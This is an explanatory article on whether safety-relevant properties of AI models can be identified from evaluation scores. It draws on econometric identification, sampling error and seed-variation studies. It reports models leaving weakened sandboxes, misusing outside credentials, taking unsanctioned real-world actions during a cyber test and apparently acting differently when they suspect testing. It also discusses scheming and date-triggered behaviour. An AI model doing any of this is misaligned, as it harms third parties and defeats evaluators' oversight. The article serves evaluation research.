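# Identifiability of safety-relevant AI properties from indirect evaluation results

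## Evaluation scores and the properties inferred from them

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable, roughly speaking, if unlimited evidence of some kind would determine its value. The idea matters in AI safety because developers, governments and outside researchers judge AI systems mostly by testing them. Tests produce scores, but the people who decide whether to release a system want to know what it can do, what it tends to do, and what it will do once millions of people use it. They infer these properties from the scores, even though quite different systems would sometimes have produced the same scores.

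### Language models and their weights

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software usually picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the program again, until the answer is complete. Because the pick is random, the same request can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting its output trigger actions, such as running a command or opening a web page.

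The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that the program multiplies and adds with to turn text into probabilities. They start at random values. The training program repeatedly takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made that token more probable, and shifts every weight a little in the better direction. Post-training then uses the same kind of small shift to make well-rated answers more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution.

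Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model tends to behave by reading them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model while it runs, gives only partial answers, so most knowledge of a model comes from running it and observing its behavior.

Users also interact with more than a model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. The two products can have very different rates of harmful assistance, so a claim about "the model" has to specify which product it covers.

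### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation has a set of tasks, an environment in which the model works on them, a grader that judges each attempt, and a score that summarizes the judgements. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with Fable 5. The grader for such a challenge can be a line of code that compares the submitted string with the flag, and the score is the share of runs in which the model submits the correct string.

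In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute ran the test to measure hacking ability, but counting these actions gives a second score from the same runs, which is evidence about the model's restraint.

When an attempt can't be graded by comparing strings, a human expert or another language model has to judge it, and the score depends heavily on the grading rule. In November 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation called Siren, which gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach) and left useful resources just outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted attempts to reach those resources separately from misuse of them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives the misuse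 rates as 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. For what appears to be a very similar test, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives 39% and 21% for the same two models. Perhaps the scenarios or the definition of a violation differed. Either way, the measured rate at which Mythos 5 leaves its sandbox depends on the test as well as the model.

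### Ability, disposition and behaviour in deployment

The safety-relevant quantity that someone actually wants to know is the *target property*. It comes in three kinds.

An *ability* is something a model can do under favourable conditions, such as supplying the scarce expertise a group would need to develop a new biological weapon. Testers can prove that a model has an ability with one clear success, but even many failures may only show that they prompted it badly.

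A *disposition* is what a model tends to do when it has both the ability and the opportunity. For example, a model may tend to leave the sandbox when a task has no other solution.

*Behaviour in deployment* is what a model does in real use, inside the company or among its customers, with whatever tools, instructions and safeguards are present. One example is the number of unauthorised actions per million customer tasks. This depends on the model's ability and disposition, and also on how often it has an opportunity to act this way. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3% of the cases where it has the opportunity. It would commit 300 violations per million tasks if one task in a hundred offered an opportunity, but 3 if one in ten thousand did.

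Evaluators can rarely measure these properties directly, so they measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the target property.

Building a weapon to find out whether Claude helps would be too dangerous, so Anthropic had participants work with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and graders marked the reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the results for two proxies in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which looks reassuring. But the graders' estimate of how long reproducing the work would take without the model nearly doubled, from 8.4 working days for the earlier Opus 5.5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2. thezvi reasonably complains that Anthropic does not specify what number would have crossed its threshold.

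A test can easily miss a rare event. An action that a model takes once in a million tasks has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in a test of 1,800 tasks. Searching records of past runs helps, but the resulting rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. The company later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The rate was therefore about one incident per 47,000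 transcripts in the first scan and one per 120 million in the widest. The second rate is far lower mainly because it counts so many runs in which no such incident could have happened.

Some properties are internal, such as whether a model treats a situation as a test. Evaluators have to infer this from signals inside the network or from what the model writes.

Developers must decide whether to release a model before they can observe its behaviour in deployment. The best available substitute is to simulate deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The sample is large, but it consists of work done inside OpenAI, and customers' tasks may be quite different.

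A proxy score can change without a proportional change in the target property. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Refusal rates have a similar weakness. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2026 that criticizes tests built on single prompts. A model may refuse a request at first and then comply after the user reframes it several times.

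### Sampling error and likelihood

Even a perfect proxy gives noisy scores. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 capture-the-flag runs, or 21%. If the runs are independent and each has the same unknown chance of an unsanctioned action, another 43 runs could easily produce 6 or 12. This variation between batches is called *sampling error*.

A *confidence interval* expresses how much room the scatter leaves. A 95% interval comes from a recipe that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, would produce a range containing the true chance about 95% of the time. For 9 heads in 43 tosses, the Wilson formula, a standard recipe that copes well with small samples, gives roughly 11% to 35%. More tosses narrow the range. For an observed share p in a large number of tosses n, the interval reaches about

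1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

to either side, so that four times as many tosses halve its width. The same 21% from 4,300 tosses would give an interval from about 20% to 22%.

*Likelihood* runs the reasoning from the other end. It is the probability of the observed result if a given hypothesis were true. Under the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, the probability of exactly 9 heads in 43 tosses is

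C(43, 9) × 0.2⁹ × 0.8³⁴ ≈ 0.146,

where C(43, 9) is the number of ways to place 9 heads among 43 tosses. For a 10% coin the same calculation gives about 0.016. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, here a little over 9: the result is about nine times more probable if the coin is a 20% coin than if it is a 10% coin. This does not make the 20% coin nine times more probable. That depends also on how plausible each coin was before anyone tossed it.

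All of this assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of heads, which is optimistic when many test tasks are variations on a few templates. Even so, reporting confidence intervals would improve on common practice. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of their 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the share of attempts that pass or fail, which can be treated like coin flips, and that benchmarks typically come without confidence intervals.

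### A narrow interval around the wrong quantity

Now suppose that all of those tosses took place on the same table, which may have a magnet under it. One hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 20% of the time everywhere, and the other is that it lands heads 20% of the time on this table and 60% of the time anywhere else. Every possible sequence of tosses on the table has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 whether there are 43 tosses or a million.

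A million tosses on the table with 20% heads would give a 95% interval from 19.92% to 20.08% for the coin's chance of heads there. Its chance of heads elsewhere could still be anything from 0 to 100%, and the only ways to learn more are to toss it elsewhere or to find a reason to believe the table makes no difference.

A confidence interval around an evaluation score covers only the error from having too few runs in the test environment, not any difference between behavior in testing and in deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example. A test finds scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by twenty percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25% and the claim is false.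 Measuring the 5% more precisely would not have revealed this. The paper adds that system cards rarely explain the step from score to safety conclusion well enough for a reader to check which conclusions would still hold given such a difference.

### From scores to a conclusion in one system card

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 is an example of inferring a property from evaluation scores. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% interval is about 2.3% to 3.9%. The drop from Mythos 5.1's 21% is far too large for sampling error to explain. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, based on these results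 and on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability work.

The 3.1% figure is arguably a ceiling for ordinary use, because ordinary tasks rarely require an escape and ordinary sandboxes are stronger. But suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

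If a model suspects it is being tested, how much harder its scores are to interpret depends on how the suspicion affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites an automated audit of the model's behaviour from a separate part of the assessment. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge working from internal readouts concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice.

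Suppose, for illustration, that suspicion always stops Mythos 5.2 from escaping. If it was suspicious in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its escape rate in the rest was 3.1% divided by 0.57, or about 5%. If it was suspicious in 95% of them, its escape rate in the rest was 62%. Both cases produce the same overall escape rate of 3.1%, with the same narrow interval. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

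## What it means for a property to be identifiable

Economists had the same difficulty more than a century ago when they tried to estimate how demand depends on price from market records. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) credits Philip Wright with noticing it in 1915. What looked like the demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards, as if buyers wanted more iron as its price rose. Wright pointed out that it was the supply curve. Demand had shifted over time, and each shift had moved the market to a different point on the supply curve. Market records contain only the points where supply and demand met, and very different pairs of curves can meet at the same points.

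Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split this kind of inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, for example from 50 completions in 1,000 runs to a chance of about 5% per run. This step is subject to sampling error, which shrinks with more data. The second step goes from the distribution to the mechanism behind it. Identification concerns this second step, and studying it means assuming that the distribution is known exactly. The coin on the magnetic table is a problem only for the second step.

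### Candidates and the results they predict

A candidate is a hypothesis about the system under test that is detailed enough to give every possible evaluation result a probability. Write θ for a candidate and P_θ for its distribution of results. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, call two candidates θ and θ′ *observationally equivalent* if they generate the same distribution:

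P_θ(y) = P_θ′(y) for every possible result y.

Each candidate generates exactly one distribution, but several candidates may generate the same one. A candidate is *identifiable* if no other candidate under consideration generates the same distribution. If every candidate is identifiable, the map from candidates to distributions is one-to-one, and anyone who knew the distribution exactly could determine which candidate generated it.

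Evaluators usually need to know only some property of the candidate, g(θ), such as its rate of harmful actions. Under Koopmans and Reiersol's definition, a property is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent candidates. The dictionary article *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) gives an example. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Enough data will show that the difference is, say, 2, but the pairs (5, 3) and (102, 100) fit equally well, so only the difference is identifiable. If someone learns from another source that μ₂ = 3μ₁, then μ₁ must be −1 and μ₂ must be −3.

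*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the definition to AI evaluation. Its candidates are "alignment hypotheses", each of which specifies how an agent would behave in every possible interaction. A hypothesis is verifiable under a given evaluation if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of results. Hardly any finite test of a language model could meet this standard, because two hypotheses can always disagree about some request that the test leaves out. Deciding whether to release the model requires much less. If all the equivalent hypotheses imply a rate of harmful actions below the developer's limit, their other disagreements don't matter for that decision.

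Whether a property is identifiable depends on which candidates one admits and on the kind of data available. Koopmans and Reiersol call the set of admitted candidates a "model", a word that in this field already means an AI system. Lewbel starts from what "would be knowable from unlimited amounts" of the type of data at hand, so a property that cannot be identified from scores may become identifiable once the evaluator collects a different kind of data.

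### When non-identifiability does no harm

A neuron in a language model multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its incoming weights, adds up the products, transforms the sum and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If someone swaps two neurons in the same layer along with all their weights, the next layer receives the same numbers as before, apart from rounding. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, and no number of the model's answers could reveal which one is in the developer's file. The weights are therefore not identifiable from the answers. This does not prevent the answers from identifying properties of the model's behaviour, because all the reordered models refuse the same requests with the same probability and are equally good at finding security holes.

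Something similar happens in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research organisation Epoch AI ranks AI models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the numbers that best fit the formula

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

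where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is a slope that governs how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them the same, so the predicted scores do not change. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty does not change the scores either. Ho and colleagues therefore have to pick one of infinitely many equivalent scales, which they do by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65 (the last two in their high settings). These values depend on the choice of scale, but o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on every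 equivalent scale, so that comparison is identifiable.

Lewbel calls such a choice of scale a free normalization if it leaves every meaningful quantity unchanged. The choice would not meet this condition if a regulator required extra safeguards for every model with a capability above 3.0, because the scale would then determine which models the rule covered. The regulator would have to specify the WinoGrande convention in the rule.

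### A harmful task completed in 5% of runs

Now suppose that a model completes some harmful task in 5% of test runs. It may fail to complete the task because it doesn't try or because it tries and fails. Let w be the share of runs in which it tries, and c its success rate when it tries. To keep things simple, assume that it would also succeed at rate c in the runs where it currently holds back. The completion rate p is then

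p = c × w = 0.05.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Share of runs in which the model tries (w) | Success rate when it tries (c) | Completion rate in the test | Completion rate if it always tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

If the test records only whether each run was completed, any given sequence of results has the same probability under every row. The product cw is identifiable, but c and w individually are not. Eisenberg and Hayashi (2013), in *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling*, call a product like this an identifiable combination and point out that such combinations can also help researchers decide what to measure next. Here, measuring either c or w separately would determine the other.

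The *compatible set* contains all the candidates that the results do not exclude. With unlimited runs and a completion rate of exactly 5%, it consists of all pairs with cw = 0.05. Since w cannot exceed 1, c must be at least 0.05, and since c is itself a success rate, it cannot exceed 1. The *identified range* of c runs from the lowest to the highest value that would remain possible with unlimited data of the same kind, so here it is 0.05 to 1. The test rules out a model that always fails, since such a model could not have completed 5% of the runs, but it leaves most values of c possible.

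More generally, the identified range of c runs from p to 1, so a lower completion rate leaves the model's ability more uncertain. If the model completed the task in every run, c and w must both be 1. If it never completed the task, c could be anything from 0 to 1, because a model that never tries provides no evidence of its ability. Koopmans and Reiersol point out that identifiability can depend on the true state of affairs as well as on the set of candidates.

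Calculus offers another way to detect the problem. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that under weak regularity conditions a set of parameters is locally identifiable (no equivalent values lie close by) exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how sharply the probabilities of the results respond to small changes in the parameters. For one run of the test, the matrix has rows (w², cw) and (cw, c²), all divided by p(1 − p). Its determinant is proportional to w²c² − (cw)², which is zero, so the matrix is singular. If c rises slightly and w falls in proportion, the results are as probable as before. A thousand independent runs multiply the matrix by a thousand, and its determinant is still zero.

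How much this matters depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. If customers will use it under the test conditions, the developer may only need to know the 5% completion rate. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone could retrain the model to try every time. The completion rate could then rise to c, which is 5% in the first row of the table and 100% in the last.

Different sets of values can have the same average, just as they can have the same product. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that a model that behaves well in every test and never in deployment has the same average over the two settings, ½, as one that behaves well half the time in both. In practice, an average can also combine different kinds of request. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that models ought to refuse, and finds that its score combines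 several behaviours that do not necessarily rise and fall together, so two models with the same score can have quite different weaknesses. The audit could not determine how many distinct behaviours there are, because statistical models with three and seven dimensions predicted the responses about equally well.

### Which failures more data would cure

The running example is a case of *structural non-identifiability*, meaning that no amount of additional data of the same kind would determine the property. The term goes back to *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), an article on how much a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internals. In *practical non-identifiability*, more data or less noisy data would be enough. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines both terms for models of living cells. A profile likelihood, which plots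 the best fit attainable at each value of a parameter, is flat when the failure is structural; when the failure is practical, the curve has a lowest point but rises too little on one or both sides to bound a confidence interval.

*An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (Kreutz, 2017) explains that averaging over repeated measurements reduces the noise, which makes a shallow curve steeper but cannot change a flat one.

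Epoch's method offers an example of the practical kind. Suppose that GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, answers none of the 50 questions on a new benchmark that is known to have a slope of 1. By the Wilson formula, its true success rate lies between 0 and about 7%, so the benchmark's difficulty is at least 5.2. But there is no upper limit, because difficulties of 20 and 200 would both make a score of zero almost certain. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches zero, so with enough questions GPT-5 would get some right, and the difficulty could be estimated from the share it got right. At a difficulty of 20, however, it would need about 34 million questions for each right answer, so waiting for a stronger AI model is much easier. Ho and colleagues find that their difficulty estimates are much more uncertain for the hardest benchmarks, and probably too high, because few AI models have scored well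 on them so far.

More runs reduce ordinary sampling error, but they don't make a property identifiable. In the running example, 50 completions in 1,000 runs give a 95% interval for the completion rate of 3.8% to 6.5%, and 5,000 in 100,000 runs give 4.9% to 5.1%. The larger sample raises the lower end of the range for c from 3.8% to 4.9% but leaves the upper end at 100%.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a structural failure in a benchmark that was already in use. In ComtradeBench an AI agent has to collect records from a simulated data service that produces errors and duplicates. The scaffold, which is the fixed software that runs the model and connects it to its tools, retried failed requests, removed the duplicates, fetched all the pages and submitted the result. That left the model with almost nothing to decide. Claude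 and Kimi, two language models from unrelated companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model in it scored 96.8. More runs would have measured the scaffold more precisely. After Zhang and colleagues handed the decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. (Some of the zeros may only show that weak models struggle to copy out a long list of records.)

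Structural and practical failures can be hard to tell apart in applications, as Kreutz concedes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the scaffold did the mechanical work and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after an error. The model never chose to skip in 120 episodes. They conclude that no number of episodes could show how skipping affects the score. This is right if the model's chance of skipping is exactly zero. But if the chance were 1%, zero skips in 120 independent episodes would still be unsurprising, and 10,000 episodes would contain about 100 skips.

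### Wrong assumptions about the test

An evaluator can also make a property identifiable by assumption. Suppose she tells the model to try its best and assumes that it did, so that w = 1. Then c is identifiable, and 100,000 runs give an estimate of 5%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. If the model tried in only one run out of ten, its success rate when it tries is 50%, far outside her interval. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, warn that a correctly identified model need not correspond to the structure behind the data. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote in 1950 that scientific honesty requires researchers to choose their assumptions from prior knowledge, and possibly for simplicity, but never because those assumptions would make an interesting quantity identifiable.

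By Koopmans and Reiersol's criterion, an assumption can be tested statistically only if it rules out some distribution of results that would otherwise be possible. Epoch's index assumes that a single number captures a model's capabilities, which rules out some distributions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, and some results don't fit it. Several Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The assumption that w = 1 rules out nothing, because any completion rate could come from a model that always tries and succeeds at exactly that rate. The evaluator therefore cannot detect her mistake from completion rates alone, however many she collects.

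Interpreting a grader's score also requires assumptions about what the grader checks. The original grader of ComtradeBench checked the form of a submission and the agent's own report of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it invented records with a consistent report, and they scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. Treating that score as a measure of accuracy meant using a wrong model of the test. Under the right model, accuracy was structurally non-identifiable from the score, because the grader could not tell invented records from real ones.

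### Whether this is only the problem of induction

A sceptic may object that all evidence is like this, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses. A bridge that has carried lorries for forty years could still collapse next week, but engineers don't worry about that possibility. The sceptic may ask why AI evaluations should have to meet a standard that no other inference meets.

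Unlike the hypothesis that steel counts Tuesdays, which has no known mechanism, the rival hypotheses about AI models are ordinary. Many weak models will try anything and mostly fail, and some very able models usually decline harmful tasks because their developers trained them to. Successful safety training on an able model would produce a high c with a low w, so an evaluator who dismissed that row of the table as far-fetched would be dismissing the outcome the developer was aiming for.

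Underdetermination matters when the equivalent candidates differ on something a decision depends on, however many candidates there are. No decision depends on which of the 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent orders of a layer's neurons is the real one. In the running example, two candidates are enough to cause a problem, because their predictions of what happens if someone retrains the model to try every time differ by a factor of twenty. The decision to publish the weights should depend on that quantity, and the evidence doesn't determine it.

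The encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* gives an example from outside AI, the origin of the idea of accident proneness. Counts of accidents per person roughly followed a negative binomial distribution, which appears when some people are inherently more likely to have accidents than others. It also appears when everyone starts out equally likely to have an accident and each accident makes the next one more likely, but researchers wrongly believed that the first explanation was the only one possible. Screening job applicants for clumsiness could prevent accidents only if some applicants are inherently more prone to them.

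Whether a property is identifiable depends on which candidate models the evaluator admits. If she admits a model that refuses every harmful request until 1 January 2028 and complies with all of them afterwards, no test before that date can make the system's later behaviour identifiable. The same problem arises for any date and any behaviour. Lewbel observes that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment, and there is no theorem for deciding which candidates to leave out. The evaluator has to justify her choice from what she knows about the system, for example from training data records that show nothing that would teach it to respond to the date.

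## Evidence that models with equal scores differ

Researchers can show that a rival candidate is realistic by building it. They can train several models by the same procedure, confirm that the models get the same score, and then test them on something else. If the results match on the second test too, an evaluator has some reason to leave out the more exotic candidates. In several experiments the results differed, sometimes by a lot.

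These experiments usually vary the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers rarely choose a seed for its effect on behaviour, so they could just as easily have released a model trained with another seed.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times. They used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

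On the standard test of 9,815 pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which includes sentence pairs where certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% with a mean of 19%, although guessing would give 50%. Across all the pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

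No copy got more than 4% of the misleading pairs right when the first sentence was in the passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers". So this training reliably produced models that fail on passives, but how well they handled swapped subjects and objects varied by chance. An evaluator with only one copy could not tell which of these results was reliable and which was due to chance.

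The good and bad copies also seem to be different kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 copies by Juneja and others. In a landscape where position represents a model's weights and height represents its error, the copies that handle word order lie in one basin and those that rely on the shortcut lie in another. A straight line between the two groups crosses a ridge of higher error.

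### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind as the training data, but kept aside for testing). This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

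Their simplest example is an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts therefore identify this difference but not β or D, much as the completion rate in the running example identifies only the product cw. Growth of 10% a day fits both β = 1.1 with D = 1, where infections peak at about 0.4% of the population, and β = 0.15 with D = 20, where they peak at 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting algorithm started.

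"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports stress tests on neural networks that were retrained with different random seeds and had nearly equal standard test scores. One case study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The standard score did little to predict which copies would do well on the stress tests, since the confidence intervals for its correlation with the stress-test scores all included zero.

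Another case study concerned gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. For the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and likewise for other professions. The difference between the two ratings measures how strongly the model associates a profession with women. Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in American jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

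The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with job statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the model type. More accurate models were hardly more stereotyped, which suggests that a developer could have achieved the same accuracy with much less stereotyping.

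Some variation between seeds is sampling error from a finite test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a sentence-pair task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation came from differences between the models.

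D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether small samples could explain such differences. They trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) would not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker in a similar study of skin conditions, where only one skin type showed a hint of variation in accuracy beyond chance (p = 0.03).

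Copies with equal scores are usually not observationally equivalent. On average, two of the ResNet-50 copies disagree on 16% of the ordinary test photographs, so a record of their individual answers would distinguish them. But people normally publish and compare the summary score, which is the same for both copies.

### Training models to disagree

Retraining with a different seed can also fail to reveal differences, because training may favour the same solution every time. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, showed this with collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data all four pictures indicated the correct label, so a model could learn the task from any of them. Ordinary training produced models that used only the handwritten digit. They scored 99.8% on collages where only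 the digit indicated the label, but about 50%, no better than guessing, where only one of the other pictures did.

Teney and colleagues trained several models at once and penalised them for relying on the same features. For each image, they computed how strongly a small change in each pixel would change a model's output. These numbers form a direction in the space of images, called the input gradient. For every pair of models, they added a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. This penalty alone mostly produced models that depended on a few isolated pixels, so they added a second one that kept the gradients close to the directions in which realistic images vary.

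With eight models and some further fine-tuning, one model in the set scored 91% when only the house number indicated the label, another scored 81% when only the clothing did, and another scored 67% when only the vehicle did. These scores are close to those of models trained directly for each case. All of these solutions were compatible with the original training data, but ordinary training had missed three of them.

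The method also works on medical images. On a benchmark for detecting tumours in tissue samples, ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on samples from new hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds. Teney and colleagues' best classifier reached 82.5%, but they needed labelled samples from the new hospitals to identify it, because accuracy at the original hospitals did not predict which classifier would do best at the new ones.

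So agreement between seeds does not show that a score identifies a property. It may only show that one training procedure keeps arriving at the same solution. That is useful to know if the model under test came from the same procedure, but a model from another developer could have arrived at a different one. (Other methods search the set of equally good models more systematically, and belong with calibration.)

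### Equal loss and different behaviour

Perhaps a more detailed score than accuracy would do better. Language models have an obvious one, the test loss, which is the average of −ln q(x) over held-out texts x, where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text. If the texts come from a distribution p, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

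which is zero only if the model gives every text its true probability.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even a divergence of zero does not determine some important behaviour. The divergence weights each text x by p(x), so texts that never occur don't count. Two models can therefore both have a divergence of zero and still respond differently to a prompt that never occurs in p.

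Reizinger and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with two rules. All a's come before any b's, and each text has equal numbers of a's and b's. A prompt like "abaa" breaks the first rule, but a model can still obey the second by completing the text with equal numbers of each letter. Ordinary models did so for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers also trained one version with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and another with examples that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but they obeyed the second rule at very different rates.

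Real language models give nearly every text some probability, so the more realistic case is a prompt that is merely very rare. Suppose that one request in a billion concerns a particular weapon. Model A refuses it 99.9% of the time and model B 0.1% of the time, and they are otherwise identical. If A matches the true distribution, B's divergence from it is

10⁻⁹ × [0.999 ln(0.999/0.001) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.999)] ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹.

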